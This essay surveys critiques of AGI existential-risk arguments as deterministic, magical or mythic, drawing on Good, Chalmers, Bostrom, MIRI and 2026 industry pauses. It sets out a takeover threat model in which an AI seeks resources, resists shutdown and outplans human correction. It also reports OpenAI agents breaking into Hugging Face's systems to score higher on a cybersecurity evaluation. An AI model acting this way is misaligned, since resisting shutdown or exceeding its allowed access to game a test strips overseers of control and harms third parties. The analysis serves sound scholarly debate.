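# Critiques of AGI risk narratives as technologically deterministic or mythic

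## The AGI risk argument and what its critics say about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match human ability across most kinds of mental work. The definition is loose and disputed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, described in Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. Some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such machines could escape human control, which could lead to extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

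Other scholars think this fear rests on a mistaken picture of technology. In their view, people who warn about AGI treat its arrival as inevitable, assume that intelligence gives unlimited power, or retell the story of the apocalypse with a computer at the centre.

### The argument, step by step

Philosophers have tried to set the case out cleanly. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate two routes to extinction. On one, people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for example by using it to design a pathogen. The other route runs through AI systems whose goals clash with human interests. Critics of AGI narratives mostly have this second route in mind, and it goes roughly like this:

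1. Developers build AI that matches humans across most mental work.
2. That AI takes over the work of improving AI, and capability climbs far past the human level.
3. Developers cannot reliably give the system the goals they intend, and high intelligence does not bring good goals along with it.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without a shutdown, so the system has reason to acquire resources and resist being turned off.
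5. People try to correct it or stop it, it outplans them, and they lose control for good.

The second step of the argument is the oldest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make.

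Good was no doomsayer, though. His paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. He expresses his worry in a subordinate clause, which makes all this conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers (2010) quoted the passage in *The Singularity* but stopped just before that clause.

Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, turned Good's reasoning into premises that a sceptic can deny one at a time. The premises are that there will be human-level AI; that if there is, AI smarter than any human will follow soon after; and that if that happens, AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice will follow soon after that. The main support for the first premise is that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. Each premise is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters", which means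 that it holds unless something stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. Chalmers also admits that the argument assumes intelligence is a quantity that can be compared between systems, so a critic who rejects that assumption can reject the argument at the outset.

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is often confused with a separate argument about computing speed. If speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on the new chips, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers calls this the "speed explosion" and points out that it is logically independent of the intelligence explosion. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but Chalmers claims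 only that the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom contributed most to the third and fourth steps, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* became the standard reference for them. He first stated them in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he defends two theses about goals.

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. We might well call this man irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, Bostrom argues, even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully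 understood them, a machine could plan brilliantly while lacking whatever it takes to understand them.

The thesis concerns which goals are possible and leaves open which ones a real system would have. Bostrom allows that people might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he adds that building one that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier". With that remark he moves from what is possible to what is likely, relying on a guess about engineering rather than a philosophical argument.

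The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, getting smarter, getting better technology and getting resources. A goal that lies in the future is more likely to be achieved if the agent is still around to pursue it, so the agent has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on survival itself. Giving a machine a modest goal doesn't remove the risk, because a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to recheck that it had really made 32.

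Bostrom qualifies this claim more than critics and popularisers tend to report. An agent without easy ways of gathering and using resources may not find expansion worthwhile. He says that rivals of similar power complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. Knowing that an agent has these reasons is also not enough to predict what it will do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, makes a more recent and much blunter version of the argument. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that developers train modern AI systems rather than designing them, and so end up with unpredictable stand-ins for the goals they wanted. It compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection optimised for passing on genes but produced, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat that now leads people to junk food. For the fourth step,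 it cites Stockfish, a chess program that pursues a win relentlessly and adapts to every obstacle without having anything like a human desire. MIRI's leadership estimates the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent if governments don't take aggressive action soon.

Not every version of the argument needs all five steps. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines a newer family of scenarios called "gradual disempowerment", in which no machine seizes control. AI replaces human labour, then human judgement in business, culture and government, until institutions slowly stop serving human interests and nobody can reverse the change. The objection to sudden explosions mostly doesn't apply to this version. Good's idea also raises fears other than a rogue machine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover as one of several challenges, alongside a takeover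 by whichever humans control the superintelligence.

### Three charges that travel together

Critics often combine several complaints. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability", presents it as "all-powerful" and amounts to "twin myths". Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, calls the feared superintelligence "quasi-magical", compares the warnings with the Book of Revelation, and describes the cataclysm in both stories as inevitable. The anthropologist of religion Jeremy Cohen, quoted in HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025), refers to both "magical thinking" and "religious imaginaries" within two sentences.

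There are really three charges in there, and they would show quite different things if they were true.

One criticism is that people talk about AGI deterministically, as something that will arrive whatever anyone decides. In the strong form Jedlička describes, technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. Scholars also distinguish several weaker kinds. The criticism is not limited to people who warn of disaster. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that essays by AI company leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, also present AGI this way, as the next in a long sequence of historical ages rather than the product of recent investment decisions.

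If the charge of determinism is right, the first step of the argument, building AGI, is a choice, and people have more say over it than they have been led to believe. That would be important, but it would not make AGI any safer once built. Calls for governments to halt AGI also depend on the critics being right about this, because a halt is possible only if AGI is not inevitable. Chalmers's "defeaters" leave room for such a decision, and MIRI's 90 percent figure is conditional on governments failing to act. It is disputed whether such a condition is enough to answer the charge. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) recognize that MIRI asks for intervention but still call its account fatalistic.

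The charge of **magic** is that the argument overstates what intelligence can do. The fifth step assumes that a clever enough system can persuade, hack or outmanoeuvre its way past any human defence. Critics reply that even a very clever system is limited by physics, missing information, slow experiments and the actions of people. A Lawfare review of a book by Becker, one of these critics, refers to the "aspiring magi of AI" and reports his insistence on physical limits. Of the three charges, this one challenges the argument most directly, because it holds that one of the steps is implausible. If intelligence yields far less power than the argument assumes, the fifth step fails, and the second may fail too. The gradual version of the argument would be less affected, because it only requires people to keep handing work over to AI.

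Critics who call the AGI risk argument a myth say its story has the shape of an apocalypse: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a final crisis, and then paradise or ruin. The resemblance is easy to see in Good's abstract, where he promises to take some of "the magic out of the brain" but ends with man building a "deus ex machina" in his own image.

If the resemblance is as close as the critics say, it explains why people find the story gripping, and perhaps why they believe it. That somewhat weakens appeals to authority. MIRI's researchers rely on the fact that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom they describe as the three most cited living AI scientists, signed a 2023 statement about extinction risk. Those signatures are weaker evidence if an old story helped persuade the signatories. But the resemblance doesn't weaken the steps of the argument itself, so the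 parallel with Revelation has no bearing on whether Bostrom is right about self-preservation.

Thelot goes further and concludes from the parallels that "the warnings are of less concern in the making of policy". This doesn't follow. Thelot's template for such stories includes a secular example, in which scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, so a warning about a real asteroid would fit it too.

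### Two senses of "myth"

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "myth", which has two meanings. In everyday English it means a falsehood, as in "the myth that we use ten percent of our brains". Scholars of religion and culture use it for a shared story that plays a fundamental role in a society and gives events their meaning, whether or not the story is true. A national founding story can be a myth in this sense and also be accurate.

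Both senses appear in writing about AI. Natale and Ballatore (2020) use the scholarly one in *Imagining the thinking machine*, which traces how a cultural myth of the thinking machine grew up alongside AI research between the 1950s and the early 1970s. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) uses the everyday one in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, which calls the smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Heaven's claim is stronger and requires evidence about machines, while Natale and Ballatore's requires evidence about people and what they wrote. Critics go wrong when they show that a cultural myth grew up around AI and then write as if they had also shown that the machine itself is unrealistic.

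### AI safety and AI ethics

Much of this argument takes place between two research communities, or at least people usually describe it that way.

The AI safety community works mainly on loss of control and catastrophe. Its researchers study how to specify what people want precisely enough for a machine to act on it, how to detect a system that is hiding its aims, and whether developers could still switch such a system off. MIRI is one of the community's older institutions. Its other institutions include the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, and the Future of Life Institute, whose March 2023 open letter asked labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months and drew more than 30,000 signatures. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the field's roots to control problems that theorists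 formulated in the mid-twentieth century. Many of its current members came to it through effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the means available, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

The AI ethics community works mainly on what AI already does to people. Its researchers ask, for example, whom a hiring or policing system gets wrong, who is accountable for the errors, and who did the labour behind the system and what they were paid. Its institutions include the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. DAIR holds that declining to build a harmful system is a legitimate result of research. Bristow and colleagues trace this community to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and science and technology studies.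 According to *Measuring the Machine (2026)*, most AI ethicists regard concern about AGI as a dangerous diversion from more pressing risks to people now. This "distraction claim" is separate from the three charges, because it concerns where attention and money go and could be true even if every step of the risk argument were sound.

Bristow and colleagues think one disagreement drives many of the others: safety researchers generally expect that uncontrollable autonomous systems will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers generally consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. They also warn that the two-camp picture is a caricature. Both communities want regulation, and both doubt that companies take their responsibilities seriously. Some researchers belong to both, and in their acknowledgements Bristow and colleagues thank readers from "Ethics, Alignment, both, and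 neither" ("Alignment" is their label for the safety side). Other researchers have tried to measure how far apart the two literatures are.

Some of the best-known critics belong to the "neither" group. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, a company building the technology, who dismissed many predictions about AI's future powers as speculative. The investor Marc Andreessen wants AI development to go faster and regards regulation as the danger. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Her objection denies the third step of the argument and does not concern inevitability, magic or the apocalypse. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the reply to it.

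## The charge of technological determinism: theory and close reading

Historians and political theorists argued about technological determinism for decades before anyone accused people who worry about AGI of it. Critics of AGI talk mostly skip that debate. It would have helped them, because they use "determinism" for several claims, some much more plausible than others.

### What determinism has meant

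The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) defended a moderate version of technological determinism in *Do Machines Make History?*. He began with Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. Heilbroner broadly agreed that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill. As evidence that technologies develop in a fixed order, he noted that inventors in different places often invent the same thing at about the same time, that technology seldom leaps far beyond what came just before it, and that people can predict its next steps with some success.

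Heilbroner also thought determinism applied only to a particular period of history, when capitalism had freed technical change but the public bodies that might steer it were still rudimentary. On this view, technology drives social change because society hasn't yet built the means to govern it.

The political theorist Langdon Winner studied the fear that technology has slipped out of human control in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He didn't think machines had wills of their own. He described "drift", in which people make thousands of separate, sensible technical decisions that together produce an outcome nobody chose, and "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. Winner's drift closely resembles gradual disempowerment, the scenario in which people hand one task after another to AI until they can't take them back. Critics today treat determinism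 as a mistake that AGI pessimists make, but anyone who finds Winner persuasive has a reason to take that scenario seriously.

In *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber (1990) distinguished three senses of the term. In the normative sense, technology dominates society because people have let efficiency displace their moral and political standards. In the "unintended consequences" sense, inventions have effects nobody planned. In the nomological sense, the laws of nature and the present state of technology determine what comes next, and society follows, whatever people want or believe. Bimber argued that only the nomological sense counts as technological determinism. The normative sense makes human attitudes the real cause, and an unplanned effect may have been avoidable.

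Almost nobody in the AGI debate is a determinist by Bimber's standard. Most critics mean something closer to the normative sense, in which people have a choice but talk of inevitability keeps them from noticing it.

Allan Dafoe (2015), a political scientist who later turned to AI governance, complained in *On Technological Determinism* that critics mainly used the term to dismiss people. He proposed a mechanism that could make history look technologically determined without being fated. Societies adopt or refuse technologies for varied local reasons, but some technologies make their owners richer or stronger in war. Societies that refuse these tend to lose ground, then copy their rivals or fall under their control. A historian who studies these events up close sees choices and accidents, but over centuries and across continents, the surviving societies look as if technology had dictated their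 path.

Japan's rulers, for example, let gun-making dwindle for some two centuries while no foreign power pressed them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed and industrialised within a few decades.

Dafoe's mechanism creates pressure only when there are rivals and the technology actually strengthens whoever has it. Most of the argument about whether anyone can stop AGI is about whether both conditions hold.

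An early example of the charge against a warning about intelligent machines is John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid's *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had written in *Wired* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves and escape control. Brown and Duguid accused him of tunnel vision for extrapolating the technology while leaving out everything society does in response. They pointed out that genetically modified food had recently looked unstoppable, until protesters, supermarkets and governments obstructed it.

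The criticism was a good point about forecasting, but the charge of fatalism fit Joy poorly. He ended his essay by urging scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research, which would make no sense if he thought the outcome was inevitable.

### The charge as critics now make it

Three recent critiques give the fullest version. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. AI Now Institute makes a similar case in its chapter on AGI mythology. The third is by O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay of December 2025 for the magazine Noema. Put together, their argument runs like this:

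1. The people who build AGI and the people who fear it both take its arrival as given.
2. That assumption is a speculation.
3. Once policymakers accept it, it limits all their other choices, when it should be one outcome among many that they could promote or avoid.
4. Public debate then turns to how to align the machine, or who should build it first, and people stop asking whether anyone should build it at all.
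5. Money, talent and laws follow the forecast, and this helps it come true.

Müller and Spielkamp supply most of the argument for the first three steps. They worry mainly about what people overlook once they treat AGI as destiny. For example, some technologists expect AI to deliver fusion power and so solve its own environmental problems. Müller and Spielkamp ask what happens if fusion comes too late, or if it fixes the energy supply but not data centres' water use.

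AI Now Institute adds that the belief that AGI is inevitable gives companies and governments an excuse. A company can say that if it doesn't build AGI, another will, and a government can put off regulating existing AI. The institute partly blames the pessimists, who encourage the idea of an arms race with China by describing AI as supremely powerful. It sees the influence of this idea in increasingly aggressive American export controls. It also thinks the pessimists' warnings work as advertising, because they draw attention to the systems the pessimists want to restrain.

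The fifth step is O’Sullivan's main subject. He calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors put money in because AGI seems near, researchers join the labs because the future seems to be happening there, and governments hold back for fear of handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research go hungry in the meantime. He thinks the vocabulary helps too. To call "alignment" the central problem is to assume that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is a technical one. He also remarks that forecasters have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century, a distance near enough to justify investment and far enough away to postpone accountability. (Who profits from all this is a separate question about motives.)

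The argument that predictions of AGI are self-fulfilling is convincing, and it doesn't depend on anybody being dishonest. But it conflicts with the claim that AGI is mere speculation. If enough money and talent can produce AGI, then AGI is possible, and it is reasonable to forecast that it will arrive if the funding continues. O'Sullivan writes that the future narrows to fit the prediction because the prediction attracted resources, not because it was accurate, but this distinction offers little comfort to somebody worried about the result.

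The opening step has the thinnest evidence. O'Sullivan reports executives declaring that AGI is coming "whether we like it or not", but he doesn't name any of them. Müller and Spielkamp quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". That is a boast about know-how, and people decide not to build plenty of things they know how to build. Their other main piece of evidence comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that business can carry on as usual only if current trends in AI effectively stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse are extrapolating, perhaps badly, to what happens if the trends continue, and they don't claim that the trends must continue.

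### Four claims inside one word

Critics who object to determinism may be objecting to any of the following claims:

- AGI will come whatever anyone does.
- AGI will come unless people deliberately stop it.
- Competition between companies and between countries makes stopping it hard.
- Once somebody builds AGI, the outcome is settled.

A person can hold any one of these and reject the others.

Few people say outright that AGI will come whatever anyone does, but the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, and that work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that competition would keep the work going, because a country that outlawed such machines would only guarantee that somebody else got them first.

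Oldenburg and Papyshev write that Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil called it inevitable that human intelligence would be surpassed, and that Bostrom also considers AGI an unavoidable milestone. But Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", in *Superintelligence*, is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. Because the conjecture depends on development continuing, it isn't a claim that AGI will come whatever anyone does.

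But the condition fails only if research as a whole stops. If the world carried on with science and permanently banned this one technology, the conjecture would be false. So Bostrom leaves much less room for a targeted ban than the word "if" suggests. He does leave the timing open, and he uses the conjecture to argue for changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones.

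Both sides usually give timing too little weight. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, points out that "inevitable" covers the entire future, and over a long enough period almost anything will happen, including human extinction. People go from "machines will surpass us some day" to "so we may as well build them now". He compares this to reasoning that someone who will die eventually might as well die today. He suggests specifying a number of years, so that people have to say whether AGI is inevitable within five years or ten. Bostrom's conjecture has no such time limit, so it can't help a government judge what it can prevent this decade.

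The most frightened writers claim that AGI will come unless people stop it. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published an article in *TIME* whose title ended "We Need to Shut it All Down". He asked for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In a footnote, Müller and Spielkamp classify the article as determinism with a "more pessimist tone". This is a strange classification. Yudkowsky may be wrong about the danger, and his remedy may be appalling, but he would not propose stopping AI by force if he accepted that nothing could stop it.

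Forecast scenarios cause the same confusion. *AI 2027*, a story of rapid AI progress from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, confidently narrates dated events, but Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) describes it as a plausible warning that doesn't present its future as inevitable. When the same group proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group believes people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down. That is a journalist's paraphrase, and a reader who knew the group only through it would conclude that its members think superintelligence is inevitable and people can change only when it arrives.

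Many company leaders claim that competition makes stopping hard, and some go partway towards calling AGI inevitable. In May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that superintelligence was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The remark about the path is a very good example of technological determinism, and it supports the critics' case much better than the line about know-how. Three years later Altman sounded different. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

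Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Ortutay (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. "Infeasible" is a prediction about what other people will do, while "undesirable" is a preference, which Amodei justifies on the grounds that the benefits of AI are great and that authoritarian states must not get there first. O'Sullivan says that when tech leaders say we can't stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". This is unfair to Amodei, who states his preference openly, but it is partly right, because a powerful person who thinks stopping is undesirable helps to make it infeasible.

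Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the outcome is settled once AGI exists. Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions is that everyone on Earth dies. His claim is about machines built with today's methods and understanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong.

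Determinism is a fair charge against Vinge and against Altman's position in 2023, and it partly fits Amodei. It mostly doesn't fit Yudkowsky and MIRI, who are fatalistic about what a superintelligence would do but think people can still choose not to build one. Critics who use the same word for both views end up accusing people who want to ban AGI of believing that a ban is impossible.

### What the textual studies found

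Some scholars have tried to do this sort of reading systematically, most of them using Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a *sociotechnical imaginary*. This is a vision of a desirable future, reachable through science and technology, that a community shares, its institutions sustain and people act out in public. An imaginary can guide what a government funds and forbids long before the technology exists.

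Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's *Talking AI into Being* (2022) applied the idea to national AI strategies, using policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, placed it in a long history of technological progress and concluded that the state must take the lead. The countries wanted different futures, however, and so laid out different paths. Bareis and Katzenbach also describe a lock-in effect, in which investments and promises create pressure to deliver what was expected. This resembles O'Sullivan's self-fulfilling prophecy, and the policy documents provide evidence for it.

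Their study is good evidence that governments talk about AI deterministically, but much weaker evidence about AGI risk narratives. A ministry that calls AI unavoidable in a plan for industrial growth is neither predicting superintelligence nor afraid of it. If anything, the study suggests that talk of inevitability is ordinary in industrial policy and that people who warn about AGI may have picked it up there.

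Oldenburg and Papyshev examine the risk narrative directly by studying three groups, each through one manifesto-like text: MIRI's *The Problem* for those who fear extinction, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for those who want to accelerate, and DAIR's research philosophy for critical scholars. They compare the texts on four dimensions: the future each one advocates, whom it presents as winners and losers, how it fits AI into the history of science, and whether it treats AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for human agency.

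Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in the views of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI presents doom as avoidable only through a global "off switch". Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but describes markets and technology as the only road to prosperity, and regulation as an obstacle. DAIR says that people can reshape or refuse AI, yet Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that its view is socially deterministic, because it expects AI to keep reproducing inequality unless communities organise to prevent it. They also say that some critical scholarship presents the harms of AI as so deeply embedded that governing it looks futile.

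People who worry about extinction tend to narrow the future down to two paths, and critics who accuse them of fatalism can do the same.

Oldenburg and Papyshev rightly call their study a snapshot. One text per group can't show how common a view is, how far members disagree, or whether the view has changed over time. MIRI is near the pessimistic end of the AI safety community, so we can learn little from its manifesto about researchers who put the danger at five percent. Andreessen is one investor and may not represent others. DAIR's document is about how to conduct research, which makes it an odd match for two texts about the fate of civilisation. Choosing manifestos also biases the result, because people write them to argue that everything depends on doing what they recommend.

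The paper's standard for determinism is a bigger problem than its sample. Oldenburg and Papyshev study how the three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", which presupposes part of the answer. They then count statements of the form "disaster will follow unless we act" as deterministic. By that standard, a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking is a determinist. They later also find a "subtle determinism" in the European Union's AI Act, on the grounds that it sorts systems into risk categories in advance. Because the concept covers MIRI, Andreessen, DAIR and the AI Act, it can't distinguish between them.

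A narrower version of their complaint holds up better. MIRI offers one remedy and treats everything short of it as close to worthless, which can lead people to overlook partial measures. This criticism doesn't require calling MIRI determinist. Oldenburg and Papyshev's alternative is to learn from observed harms, try policies on a small scale and revise them. They raise the obvious objection themselves, that a society may get no second chance after losing control of a superintelligence. They answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. They admit that whether this will continue is an open question, and MIRI and its critics disagree on that question.

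### The reply from people who want to slow down

The best-known reply from inside the AI safety community is *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts. Grace observed that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly tried to make it safe and had hardly considered delaying it. They assumed that slowing down was impossible or too radical to mention. In criticizing her own community, Grace conceded a good deal to the critics, because as of 2022 people in AI safety did often behave as though AGI were inevitable, whatever they would have said if asked.

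Grace thought they were wrong, and she listed many technologies that people have held back despite their value, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified crops, geoengineering and a good deal of medicine. Such restraint is so common that people seldom notice it. She noted that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A for about thirty years, although the infection kills around half a million people a year.

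She also questioned the arms race. The winner of a normal race gains something, but if this race produces a machine that kills everybody, the winner dies too. The sensible move is then to stay out and persuade the others to do the same.

Dafoe's theory makes the list less reassuring. A country that forbids human cloning or delays a vaccine doesn't give its rivals a military advantage. The competitive pressure Dafoe describes applies to technologies that bring wealth and power, and AI short of superintelligence plainly brings both. Grace's point that the prize is suicidal would remove this pressure only for governments that believe it and can tell where the useful machines end and the lethal ones begin.

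Borretti expects superintelligence to ruin humanity, but he argues from the state of the industry that nothing makes it inevitable. He counts two frontier AI companies, in the same city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars and hiring from the same small pool of people, and only two countries, America and China, in the race. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons once looked harder to prevent, when countries such as Sweden and Indonesia wanted them. He adds that China's government can understand as well as any other why building a machine that destroys everyone would be against its interests.

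Borretti is a counterexample to the general charge of determinism. Despite an extreme fear of superintelligence, Borretti mainly argues that people can refuse to build it.

Yet Borretti also agrees with the critics about his own side. His impression is that many AI safety people, perhaps most, believe superintelligence is inevitable, and that this is why they look for a way to make it go well without asking whether one exists. This matches what Grace described four years earlier. It also matches O'Sullivan's complaint about the word "alignment" almost exactly, even though O'Sullivan, an English lecturer, thinks superintelligence is a story that serves power, and Borretti, a blogger, thinks it will kill us.

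Many people at MIRI would even support O'Sullivan's remedies, which are international agreements limiting the most dangerous AI research and a rule that developers must show their systems are safe before deploying them.

### The pauses of 2026

Until recently this was an argument about what companies would do if they were ever worried enough. In 2026 some of them slowed down.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. Some OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow it down.

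"Pacing" has become the usual word for this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts the passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

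The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect from the delay. In the group's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Six weeks can shrink to two or three days because Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued the rest of its research. Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. Six weeks may well be a lot for a company to give up when its rivals are a few months behind, but the delay barely changes the date when someone builds a dangerous system.

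Lifland estimates that other measures would delay AI progress more. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Applying this to every incremental improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which would delay those milestones by about two weeks and four weeks if it were kept up throughout the period of rapid progress. These delays are medians from wide distributions, and the model behind them was built by people who expect AI to speed up AI research dramatically. Anyone who doubts that has little reason to trust the exact numbers.

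The pauses refute the strongest form of the claim about competition, that no company in a race can ever slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both did, and Anthropic did so without an accident forcing it to. The pauses also support the critics' basic point that people decide the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project's own model takes policy choices as inputs and gives different dates for different choices, so the project can't believe that the date is fated.

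But the pauses were small enough for companies to keep up with their rivals, as Dafoe's theory would predict. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. No company can arrange such a deal alone. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same trap, in which everyone might privately agree that racing is madness but nobody wants to be the one urging caution while the others pull ahead.

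After Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". The later six-week delay is some evidence against his view, though a delay that short is far from giving up development.

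*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a better objection to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, and he writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but he asks who gets to choose. Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed limiting the pace of development, and Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself. Amodei does ask for binding law, including mandatory outside testing and the power to block models whose safety lags behind their capability. Still, the pauses so far have been private decisions that the public learned about from essays and interviews. People who made the charge of determinism because they wanted democratic control of technology have won the argument that someone can choose, but they still have no say in the decisions.

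### Will there be chances to intervene?

A more optimistic argument is based on human choice. Even if superintelligence is possible and might have goals that clash with ours, a series of events would have to happen before it could destroy us, and people could intervene at any of them. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and reconstruct it from the popular press.

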